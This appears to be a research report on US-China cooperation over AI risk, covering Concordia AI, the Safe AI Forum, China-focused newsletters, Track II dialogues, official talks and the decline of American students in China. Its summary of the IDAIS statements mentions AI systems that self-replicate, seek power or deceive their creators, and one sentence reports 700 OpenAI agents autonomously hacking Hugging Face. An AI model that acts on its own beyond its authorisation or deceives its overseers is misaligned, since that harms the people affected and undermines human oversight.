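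Tse can agree with Beijing on a point and still be right, and some of Concordia's work is unwelcome to Chinese companies. Its first monitoring report found that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in every area, while the biological risk of the Chinese company Tencent's Hunyuan models had risen steeply. An organisation that existed to flatter Chinese industry would be unlikely to publish that finding. Concordia's newsletter also reported CAICT's low ranking of loss of control, which weakens Tse's case that China takes the danger seriously.

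Maxwell reports that Concordia's talks during the visit to America covered possible international efforts to slow AI development, only weeks after China's Foreign Ministry had dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Concordia may have real freedom to discuss ideas the ministry dislikes, or it may be able to explore them in private meetings abroad but not in print at home.

Concordia is therefore probably most reliable on what Chinese documents contain, who wrote them and how models perform in tests, much of which outsiders can check. Its view of the leadership's intentions calls for more caution, and its silence about censorship or the army is not a sign that there is nothing to report. Concordia has reasons to emphasise cooperation, but analysts in Washington face pressures too. CSET, for example, has testified to the House Judiciary Committee on protecting America's advantages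 over China in advanced AI, and having Congress in its audience gives it reasons to emphasise competition.

### The Safe AI Forum

The Safe AI Forum works from outside China and arranges the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It does not try to summarise Chinese policy. Above all, it needs well-known scientists, such as Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, to attend and sign a joint statement, which would have little influence without them.

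The forum began in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI, which received and managed its money, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced in May that the forum had become an independent American nonprofit. The separation is incomplete, since FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the forum's board in a personal capacity and the two teams planned to stay in close contact. This is sensible for a young organisation, but it means that two organisations listed separately share some of their leadership.

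FAR.AI's announcement doesn't list the forum's funders or the size of their grants. The forum's finances are still easier to examine than Concordia's, because American law requires a nonprofit of its kind to make its annual tax returns public. Those returns show total income but don't have to include donors' names. An outsider can learn roughly how much the forum costs, but may not be able to tell whether it could keep running if it lost one large grant.

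### Research groups that read Chinese sources

The Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative specialises in judging how much political weight a Chinese statement carries. In 2024 Carnegie analysed a paper in which the computer scientist Gao Wen and his co-authors warned that an AI able to improve itself would by default cause a catastrophe. The argument was familiar to researchers elsewhere, but Carnegie paid attention because Gao sat on high-level advisory bodies and was then the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. Recognising his importance required someone who follows Chinese politics, not only someone who could translate the paper.

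CSET works on a larger scale, producing translations and data on patents and advanced chips. It serves American officials who worry about Chinese competition as well as people who worry about catastrophic risk. Its purpose is therefore broader than that of the AI risk field, but a change in Washington's priorities could shift its staff who read Chinese to work on chips or the military.

The Asia Society relies more on travel. Graylin and colleagues combined notes from three contributors who attended the 2026 conference in Shanghai and an analysis by Kristy Loke. Loke studies Chinese AI governance on a fellowship at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Visits are useful because people speak more freely in conversation than in print, but a few days at a conference cannot replace contacts who answer questions during the rest of the year.

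At IAPS, the three researchers named earlier do the China work. The Oxford groups have even fewer people working on China, but they help to arrange meetings. At the 2025 conference, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Oxford China Policy Lab ran a workshop on early warning and AI crises with Concordia, Carnegie and two Tsinghua institutes. These six organisations, from three countries, cooperated on the problem that the two governments took up a year later. Participants agreed not to attribute remarks to individuals, so any influence the workshop had on the official plans is difficult to trace.

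### Newsletters as shared infrastructure

Organisations where no one reads Chinese rely on newsletters to learn which documents deserve attention. Jeffrey Ding runs one of these, ChinAI, alongside his job as an assistant professor at George Washington University. In *ChinAI #343*, he describes its translations as "(sometimes) weekly". They are free to read, and he asks readers who can afford it to subsidise the others. According to ChinAI, the money also pays outside contributors, and readers help choose the next document to translate.

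ChinaTalk reaches many more people, but covers technology and relations with China generally. Its *Our Year in Review* reports 10,000 to 15,000 listens per podcast episode and claims a larger newsletter audience than any other think tank on Substack, where the next largest has 35,000 subscribers. It also calls US-China technology an "underserved niche". ChinaTalk has an interest in saying so because it depends on this niche, though its audience does suggest that many readers want the material.

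The newsletter *AI Safety in China* is closest to what the AI risk field needs, but it had only a little over 1,000 subscribers in April 2025. The subscriber count is a poor measure of its influence, since a few hundred of the right readers would include most people who work on the subject in English. Its dependence on a small staff is a bigger concern. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) apologised for being late and explained that Concordia had been busy with the AI summit in Paris and with other research. The summit took place on 10 and 11 February, and the issue describing it appeared on 2 April. Readers most need the newsletter during busy periods in diplomacy, when its writers have the least time to produce it.

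The newsletter has since come out more regularly, with briefs on 10 and 23 September and 15 and 29 October 2026. But it still relies heavily on Gabriel Wagner, so the delays could easily return if he fell ill or changed jobs.

### Money

The available figures suggest that much of this work costs little by the standards of AI companies. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety, recommended $35,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, for research at the Oxford Martin initiative. The grant was not specifically for China work, and one small grant cannot show how much the Oxford group spends. Money for one organisation often passes through another, as it did here, which makes it harder to work out who depends on whom.

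Independent groups in China have fewer sources of funding. EconoTimes quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote about the subject for ChinaTalk, saying they have "basically no money". Donors in China gave charities cash and goods worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but nobody has published the share for AI safety. Twenty of the 28 research groups in Concordia's 2026 report are at universities, which fits Corvino's view that the system favours established institutions.

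China's law on foreign nonprofits makes it hard for Western foundations to fill the gap. A foundation without a registered office in China must run a temporary project through a Chinese partner and pay for it through the partner's bank account. A Chinese safety group must find a willing partner or a foreign backer with an office in China, sell its services to companies, or work inside a university. Each option gives someone else some control over what the group does. Concordia has operated under these conditions for years, so it must have found a workable arrangement, but other groups cannot easily copy that arrangement without knowing what it is.

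### Dependence on a few people

Some of these organisations are linked through individual staff. Kwan Yee Ng manages Concordia's dealings with the United Nations, the international AI summits and unofficial dialogues, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she is also an affiliate. She previously worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a prominent scholar of international relations. She and Tse both spoke for Concordia about its October visit to America. Scott Singer co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative, according to a Carnegie page by Singer and Munga (2026) presenting the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large international review of the risks of AI. The report (2026) lists both Ng and Singer as contributors.

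Much of the English-language research on China's AI safety institute also comes from the same people. Elmgren and Guest wrote the 2024 study of possible Chinese counterparts. They then worked with Singer on Carnegie's June 2025 paper about the new association and an October article for AI Frontiers. An official who read all of these would see three publishers agreeing, though only three people wrote the pieces. Their shared interviews and earlier work probably make the later pieces better, but they also make it less likely that anyone will notice a mistaken assumption.

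The damage from losing an organisation would depend on what it provides. If *AI Safety in China* stopped, readers would still learn about the most important documents. ChinAI covered CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety as well as Concordia did, and an AI model could summarise many others. Researchers elsewhere could also take over Concordia's monitoring of models, which uses several published tests. Replacing Concordia's place on the standards group, or its working relationship with the Shanghai laboratory, would take years and might need official approval.

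Closing one of the research groups would do less damage, because its staff would take their knowledge with them. Elmgren, who had several employers before IAPS, could presumably continue his research at another think tank. But if he left the field, IAPS would lose his contacts even if it stayed open. ChinAI depends almost entirely on Ding. Its archive would survive without him, but somebody else would have to choose and check new translations.

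Funders could reduce this dependence fairly cheaply by paying for a second person to share important contacts and asking an outsider to check a sample of the work. They could also fund a rival to Concordia, but that might be a mistake if both competed for the attention of the same few Chinese scientists. Paying for a deputy who already knows those scientists would probably be a better use of the money, if Concordia wanted one and could legally accept the grant.

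## How unofficial dialogues work and what they have produced

Two series of unofficial talks on the dangers of AI between Chinese and Western experts have lasted long enough to judge. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Its members are mostly security specialists, who discuss war and crisis in private. The Safe AI Forum arranges the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in 2023 and bring together well-known scientists who sign public statements.

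### From the first approach to the final briefing

A dialogue begins when someone on one side approaches someone on the other. In July 2019 Tsinghua held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, the former vice-minister who leads the Tsinghua centre, and the first round took place three months later. Fu's deputy, Xiao Qian, described the dialogue's origins at a public Brookings panel, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

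What a dialogue can do depends largely on who takes part, because former officials alone may misunderstand the technology and engineers alone may agree on something that no government would consider. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team in recent years, was the Pentagon's top policy official under Joe Biden, so he knows what an American government might accept. The team has also included Chris Meserole, a specialist in AI safety, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games.

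University staff in China also normally need approval to attend a meeting abroad or host a foreign delegation. Participants rarely describe this step in public. When a Chinese expert does not appear, the foreign side may never learn whether the person was busy, uninterested or forbidden to come. Fu Ying, the retired vice-minister in charge of the Tsinghua team, probably helped it because she would know what the authorities were likely to tolerate. Xiao said the talks became harder when Washington announced more sanctions.

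Meserole says the two teams agreed at the start to keep the talks private and published nothing for the first few years. They met in neutral countries with money from two foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). Other dialogues keep the conversation private but name the participants. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists both delegations to an off-the-record meeting in Beijing. Privacy lets participants depart from their government's position, but outsiders must rely on their accounts of what happened.

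Even in private, people tend to recite official positions, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams tried several ways to avoid this. Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos, including one on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought the memos had the most effect. If each side believes the other does not understand the dangers, each has a reason to cut corners and deploy military AI quickly. The memos showed both teams that their counterparts did understand.

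Schneider added imaginary crises, such as an accident with an AI-enabled weapon. She wrote them so that either country could have caused them, which made it harder for anyone to defend a side. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and the differences between their proposals showed what each feared most. When they met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team.

Participants say little in public about interpreters. The Chinese members of the 2025 panel spoke English, which is convenient but probably favours people who have studied or worked abroad over officials and engineers who have not. Software is an imperfect substitute for an interpreter. Brookings' automated transcript quotes Xiao as asking "Why not challenge the U.S.", although the rest of the sentence makes clear that she was proposing a glossary agreed between China and the US. Brookings warns that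 the transcript may contain errors, but a reader searching it for Chinese attitudes could easily quote the mistaken line.

The two teams wrote the glossary because they found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms. A working group compared what each side meant by phrases such as "meaningful human control", and the teams published the result in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua member, said in a China Daily report that the group wanted to understand why the definitions differed as well as to agree on them. Xiao took encouragement from the five recognised nuclear powers, which had needed ten years to produce a glossary of nuclear terms.

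Participants who want a joint text must agree on every sentence. Some convenors avoid this by writing their own report. Thornton and Sparkman (2026) did so after a broad US-China meeting in May 2026, which allowed them to record that participants disagreed about the causes of the current tensions. A signed statement carries more weight, but one reluctant signatory can weaken it.

Translation can also change a text after everyone has agreed to it. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement from the latest IDAIS meeting in the original English and in what it calls the official Chinese translation. In the English, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命). The signatories ask states to "commit to prevention efforts" in the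 English, but to commit to working together (共同努力) on prevention in the Chinese. One careful bilingual editor could have caught both the wrong figures, which are probably a slip, and the second difference, which affects what the signatories are asking governments to do.

Finally, someone has to report the results to the governments. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former American official who has taken part in the dialogue for seven years, said officials might listen because they rely on outsiders to explore possible agreements. They have no time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of each question. They can also deny any connection with an idea that goes badly, but the same freedom lets them ignore the results. Edelman's Brookings colleague Ryan Hass said he had met scepticism about unofficial talks both inside government and since leaving it.

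### Five meetings of scientists

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first IDAIS meeting on 31 October 2023. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, the day before the British government's AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists 19 signatories, four from institutions in China. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the signatories wrote that AI might pose an existential risk and called for an international process to coordinate work on advanced AI. China signed the summit's declaration the day after the IDAIS meeting, but governments usually settle such texts well in advance, so the scientists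 can have had little influence on it.

The Beijing meeting of 10 and 11 March 2024 produced the best-known statement. It proposed "red lines" for AI: no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. The convenors did not name the officials, whose enthusiasm could have been politeness to famous guests rather than support for the proposal.

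In Venice, from 5 to 8 September 2024, the group discussed how to enforce the red lines. The signatories wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and early-warning thresholds that would trigger stricter tests before a model reached a red line. They also wanted developers of the most capable models to present a detailed argument that a system was safe. Their recommendations, which Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, include independent funds for safety research that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. The scientists presented the statement to a group that included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Former leaders can help scientists reach policymakers but can't adopt policy themselves.

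The Shanghai meeting of 22 to 25 July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people. Besides giving the warning about current systems described earlier, the signatories asked for compulsory safety tests and for red lines that an international body could verify. They again met senior Chinese officials, along with executives of Chinese technology companies. The signatories included two people from the think tank CAICT. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory helped host the meeting, attended but is not on the list of signatories, although two of his researchers are. Attendees therefore cannot all be counted as supporters of the appeal. Zhou may simply have avoided signing public appeals, so the absence of his name is weak evidence about his views.

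Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Work also goes on between meetings. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the Safe AI Forum's head led a delegation to Yao's college in Beijing the month before the London meeting.

The London group shifted its focus from loss of control to misuse. It predicted that people with very few resources would be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year, and expected biological misuse to follow. It asked governments to set thresholds above which the law would require developers to test models before release. It also recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of models whose weights anyone can download, because developers cannot recall such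 models.

The London statement described loss of control, the scientists' original subject, mainly as a future risk. Three months later, 700 OpenAI agents acting on their own hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so the scientists may have moved on from the subject slightly too soon. Lim and Kok mention the incident among the reasons for new calls for common safety standards.

### The official talks

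Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from the science, industry, planning and internet authorities. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement.

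Hass called the Geneva talks "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda, although China-US Focus reports that they had spent months preparing. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between political and technical delegates, and advise both governments to send senior officials together with real technical experts. Unofficial dialogues have had longer to solve this problem, and their convenors can invite both political and technical people and change the invitation list for the next meeting.

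There was no second round under Biden, but he and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi said in Busan in 2025 that they would keep cooperating on AI, and in Beijing in May 2026 they returned to the idea of official talks. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, write that the two presidents agreed to launch a dialogue, while Lim and Kok write that they discussed the idea without formalising it. In July, Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former American officials' argument that Washington would learn about China's progress and weaknesses from safety talks even without an agreement.

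After meeting He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", diplomatic wording that can describe talks in which the two sides disagreed considerably.

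Trump was less encouraging in public. On the morning of 24 September, before his summit with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with Bessent's proposal. The two governments nevertheless announced both the dialogue and the incident channel by the end of the summit.

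Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, pointed out that the notification proposal leaves out private companies. In the Hugging Face case, a company's agents did the damage, and a government can report only what the company has noticed and told it. Harjani also questioned whether officials would use the mechanism effectively.

Bessent said in November that the new dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which did not list the delegates. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that did not resolve the disputes over AI chips and export controls.

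Accounts differ on the scope of the military AI understanding reached in Shenzhen. AsiaOne reported that it calls for humans to take part in all military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that the understanding covers major decisions, which could leave out a drone choosing a single target. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, so there is no official text to check. Udinmwen adds that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how it would work.

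### What the unofficial talks can take credit for

Agreed texts are the easiest result to confirm. IDAIS has published five statements, and Brookings and Tsinghua have published three reports on terminology. The statements show what the signatories think but do not commit their employers. The head of CAICT's AI institute signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, four months before CAICT published its "medium-low" rating of loss of control.

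The evidence that the talks changed anyone's views is weaker. Most of it comes from participants, who naturally want to believe their time was well spent. Meserole's account of the memos is the most convincing, because he names a specific false belief and explains how the exchange corrected it. Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese players, said the war games helped him understand how AI might cause a conflict to escalate. The teams continued to disagree on some questions. After five years, Hass still found his Chinese colleagues more doubtful that AI would ever match general human intelligence. Neither series seems to have surveyed participants before and after a meeting, although a short anonymous questionnaire would cost almost nothing.

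In 2025, Xiao thought that the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts, but that tension between the governments had limited its progress. Xiao and colleagues count 14 rounds by June 2026, up from 11 by January 2025. The dialogue has therefore kept people in contact at a steady pace of about two rounds a year, through a pandemic and two changes of American president, which is an achievement regardless of what the governments did with the results.

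The strongest claim that these dialogues changed policy concerns nuclear weapons. Kahl said that the teams had found common ground on human control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Biden and Xi later endorsed the principle. He did not say that the dialogue led to the endorsement, but Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the dialogue, attributed the presidents' agreement to the glossary.

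Forrest's version is hard to believe. The glossary came out only three months before the Lima meeting, and the United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. By 2024, only China's willingness to say the same thing jointly needed explaining. The Tsinghua team may have helped there by telling officials in Beijing that the Americans were serious and the wording was harmless. This is plausible, since Fu Ying's centre has the contacts, but no Chinese official has publicly confirmed it.

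It is also unclear whether unofficial dialogue influenced the outcome in Shenzhen. In the June 2026 collection, Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre proposed extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons and suggested that unofficial talks could work out the definitions. In November the presidents reportedly agreed on something broader than Sun's proposal. His proposal came first, but Xi had been calling for human control of AI in general, and Bessent did not mention any outside advice.

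Zhang Ya-Qin has made the strongest claim about IDAIS's influence on policy. In the announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference in writing policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know, but he helped found the series and named no regulation. A Chinese policy document that cited a statement, or an official who described using one in drafting, would be much better evidence.

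The clearest sign of influence may lie outside government. The July 2025 risk framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory has much the same structure and subjects as the Beijing and Venice statements combined, and a researcher from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. The Chinese team could have taken the structure from Western companies, which had already published frameworks with thresholds. Even so, the people and ideas overlap more closely here than in any of the government cases.

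The evidence that the London statement influenced official talks is weaker. Its signatories called on the United States and China in particular to stop dangerous abilities from spreading to criminals and terrorists, and a month later Bessent described the planned official talks in similar terms. But Edelman says both governments were already worried about non-state actors using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so scientists and officials were probably responding to the same events.

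### The Pugwash precedent

Supporters of these dialogues often compare them to the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons, and two years later about thirty people met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels says they influenced several treaties, including the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and the 1972 limit on missile defences. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting and helped pay for the Brookings dialogue, so he has a reason to favour the comparison.

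The comparison with Pugwash holds in some respects. Both efforts rely on scientists whose reputations get them a hearing with rival governments, and both use private discussion to look for ideas that officials cannot yet propose. The history of Pugwash also shows that these channels depend heavily on government permission, and can close for decades even if no scientist wants them to. A Chinese physicist, Zhou Peiyuan, attended the first conference, but China stopped taking part in the early 1960s and returned only in the 1980s.

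The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on who controls the technology. Nuclear weapons belonged to governments, so a scientist who persuaded a few leaders might change policy. Edelman notes that private companies developed AI and no state has a monopoly on it, so a scientist today has to persuade company executives as well. Gardels hopes that "disinterested" scientists can restrain the companies, but the Venice signatories included the chief scientist of Zhipu and a researcher at Anthropic. Such people are not disinterested, though they understand the systems better than outsiders do and can change how their employers work.

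Arms control agreements were also easier to verify. Instruments can detect a large nuclear explosion from another continent, but no one has a comparable way to check from abroad what a company is training a model to do. The Venice group asked for research on this problem. Until someone solves it, scientists can agree on a red line but can't tell their governments how to detect violations.

Historians are also unsure how much Pugwash achieved. The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both governments and made an agreement more likely even without the conferences. Historians still cannot easily separate the effects of the conferences and the crisis, so it is too early to expect a firm answer about IDAIS, which is three years old.

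### The same people at every meeting

One criticism of these dialogues is that organizers keep inviting the people they can already reach, who are often the most worried about AI. The names on the first four IDAIS statements provide a rough way to check this.

| Meeting | Signatories | Had signed an earlier statement |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | – |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 11 (46%) |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 16 (52%) |
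| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 21 (66%) |

The share of returning signatories rose each time. Some rise was to be expected, since the pool of earlier signatories grows with every meeting, and the lists include a few of the convenors' own staff. Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped convene the Venice meeting, is missing from its list, so the true share for Venice may be slightly higher.

But most of the repeat signatories came from institutions outside China. In Shanghai, eight of the 15 signatories from institutions in China were new, compared with three of the other 17. The new signatories from China included the two from CAICT and a co-founder of the AI company StepFun. Altogether, 25 people based in China signed at least one of the four statements, which is a small group but larger than the handful of professors whom foreigners usually quote.

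The overlap in participants between different series is more worrying. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the 14 members of the steering committee for another scientific exchange, held in Singapore in May 2026. Eight of them had signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, including four of the five members from institutions in China. The fifth, Zhou, had attended an IDAIS meeting. The committee also included Meserole, who helped to found the Brookings dialogue. Agreement between IDAIS and the Singapore group is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

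Convenors have not answered this criticism directly, but they have defended inviting the same people back. Meserole said that private dinners during the first rounds built relationships that sustained the Brookings dialogue during the pandemic, when the teams could meet only online. Kahl presented the "consistent teams" as a strength. Newcomers would also have to repeat earlier discussions before saying anything candid, and the glossary would have been very difficult to write with a different group each time.

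Xiao offered a partial solution. She said the Chinese delegation has a pool of 20 to 30 experts behind it who cannot attend every round but contribute in other ways and hold their own meetings. This spreads what the delegates learn, although one centre still chooses the pool. The American team could do something similar. IDAIS could also give more of its foreign places to newcomers, since most of its Western signatories already know one another and can talk without travelling to Shanghai.

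## Why fewer Western analysts have lived in China since 2020

Some people who work on China in the AI risk field first lived there as students. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum took a master's degree at Tsinghua, and Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, studied in Fujian. Far fewer Americans have studied in China since 2020.

### How many Americans study in China

The longest series of figures on American students in China comes from Open Doors, an annual survey by the Institute of International Education (IIE). Its *China Fact Sheet 2025* (2026) reports 11,639 students in the academic year 2018/19 and 211 in 2021/22, when China had closed its borders to almost all foreign students. The Christian Science Monitor's *Only 700 Americans are studying in China* put the number at about 700 in the spring of 2024. Camp's *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?* reports that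 the American embassy in Beijing counted 1,104 by asking Chinese universities, shortly before the ambassador left in January 2025.

| Period | American students in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 11,639 | Open Doors |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 | Open Doors |
| 2020/21 | 382 | Open Doors |
| 2021/22 | 211 | Open Doors |
| 2022/23 | 469 | Open Doors |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 | Open Doors |
| Spring 2024 | About 700 | The Christian Science Monitor |
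| Before January 2025 | 1,104 | US embassy, via Camp |

Two of these figures, 700 and 1,749, are for the same academic year. Open Doors counts everyone who earned credit at an American university for study in China at any time that year, including in summer courses. The newspaper's figure is for a single moment, so it would miss students who had gone home at Christmas or had not yet arrived for the summer. The embassy's count was probably also a snapshot, and it may have included Americans taking full degrees at Chinese universities, whom Open Doors leaves out. The rise from 700 to 1,104 could therefore reflect different methods as much as a recovery.

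The most quoted recent figure for US students in China, "fewer than 2,000", comes from the US-China Education Trust's March report, *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026). It seems to be based on the Open Doors figure for 2023/24 rather than a new count, although *Fewer US students are studying in China* (2026) presents it as the number for 2026. In October, Ng's *Should young Americans study in China?* (2026) still gave 1,749 as the latest figure.

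Most of these students will not become analysts. The majority are undergraduates on short courses, according to the US-China Education Trust. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026) reports that, across all countries, 62% of Americans who study abroad go for a summer or for eight weeks or less. If the share is similar in China, about 660 of the 1,749 students stayed longer.

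The pandemic explains why the number of American students in China collapsed, but not why it has recovered so little. By 2023/24, American study abroad as a whole had recovered to 298,180 students, according to IIE (2025), but only 0.6% of them studied in China.

There is much less evidence about other Western countries. China had 380,000 foreign students from 191 countries in 2024/25 (Wang 2026, *China attracts 380,000 international students in 2024-2025*), but that total does not show how many were European. The Trust's working group met the British, Australian and New Zealand embassies in Beijing but published no student numbers for their countries. Journalists, who also gain first-hand knowledge of China, have lost access too. In March 2020 China expelled most of the American reporters working there for the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*.

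### What the Trust's working group did

The Trust is a Washington nonprofit that promotes educational exchange. Its working group had eight members, mostly China scholars and former officials, under David Lampton, a professor emeritus at Johns Hopkins University. Between September 2025 and January 2026 they consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals, and in December most of them went to Beijing. They spoke to the FBI and the office that oversees American intelligence, and to China's education ministry and the Communist Party's International Department. The US embassy in Beijing paid for the work.

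The working group consulted well-placed people and did not conduct a survey. Of the 57 organisations in the appendix, 32 are universities, study centres or other educational bodies, which naturally favour educational exchange. The group did not measure how many students had changed their plans or why, so its list of causes is better evidence that each obstacle exists than of how much each one matters.

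The loss of US government funding is the easiest cause to document. The US government ended Fulbright exchanges with China and Hong Kong in 2020, and the Peace Corps left China the same year. The Boren awards, which prepare students for national security jobs, no longer fund study on the mainland. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Sam Trizza won a $30,000 Boren fellowship but had to give it up because he wanted to go to Nanjing. Chinese scholarships could replace some of this funding, but many students are reluctant to accept them.

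Universities have also become more cautious. Dickinson College in Pennsylvania suspended its China programme because the State Department advised Americans to reconsider travelling there. Some states have passed laws that led public universities to cancel study trips or ban orders of Chinese books and datasets. In August 2026 the University of North Carolina closed its programme after new and unclear federal restrictions, according to Rosie Levine and Rush Doshi in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow's China Experts*.

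Other obstacles come from the Chinese side. China refuses visas to some scholars because of what they study, and it has stopped a small number of foreigners from leaving the country. Levine and Doshi write that two American academics who went to China for their work are now in detention that the State Department considers wrongful. Such cases frighten parents and university lawyers far more than their rarity justifies.

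Many students also believe that spending time in China will keep them from getting a security clearance, and therefore a government career. Levine, who runs the Trust and organised the project, told The PIE News' *US to face "critical shortage" of expertise on China* (2026) that there is no "clear evidence" of this. This belief alone is enough to keep people away, and longer waits for clearance give it some basis. Levine also said that the government cannot hire enough people with first-hand experience of China. If students are wrong about clearances, correcting them would be one of the cheapest remedies.

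The working group says little about the decline before the pandemic. The number of American students in China peaked at nearly 15,000 in 2011/12 and had fallen by more than a fifth by 2018/19. In *Fewer US students are studying in China*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua blames Donald Trump's trade war, but almost all of the fall came before the tariffs of 2018, and the number held steady in the first academic year after them. Lampton blames Xi Jinping's early restrictions on archives and fieldwork, which fits the timing better, although undergraduates on language courses rarely need archives. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations adds that Americans now see fewer economic opportunities in China. That may matter most for ordinary students, who in the 2000s could expect to find a job there.

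### How long the shortfall takes to reach policy work

Americans who study abroad typically do so at about 20. According to Schneider, many entry-level jobs in China policy require a two-year master's degree, and most graduates also have to intern for six months or more before getting a full-time job. A student who would have gone to Beijing in autumn 2020 could therefore have been ready for a first job in about 2025.

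The gap should now be visible among the youngest analysts. In the three academic years from 2020 to 2023, 1,062 Americans studied in China, compared with about 35,000 had the earlier rate continued. Some of those who missed out will have gone later as graduate students, but most will have chosen another country or another career. This smaller cohort will reach mid-career in the mid-2030s, which roughly matches the Trust's warning of a critical shortage "within a decade" as today's specialists retire.

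Senior experts take even longer to train. In 1977 Michel Oksenberg, the China specialist on the National Security Council staff, asked how the government could ensure that in 15 to 20 years it had 25 to 35 first-rate China intelligence analysts aged 40 to 55. He predicted that without action there would be no such group. On his timetable, the missing students of 2020 to 2023 would leave a gap among senior analysts around 2040.

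Warnings like these deserve some skepticism. Schneider quotes a 2015 article by Peter Mattis, a former intelligence analyst. In it, a leading academic complained, some 35 years after Oksenberg, that universities were still not training enough people to study China's military. People have predicted or described a shortage of China specialists even as student numbers have varied widely. Either the shortage is permanent or specialists tend to see one regardless of student numbers.

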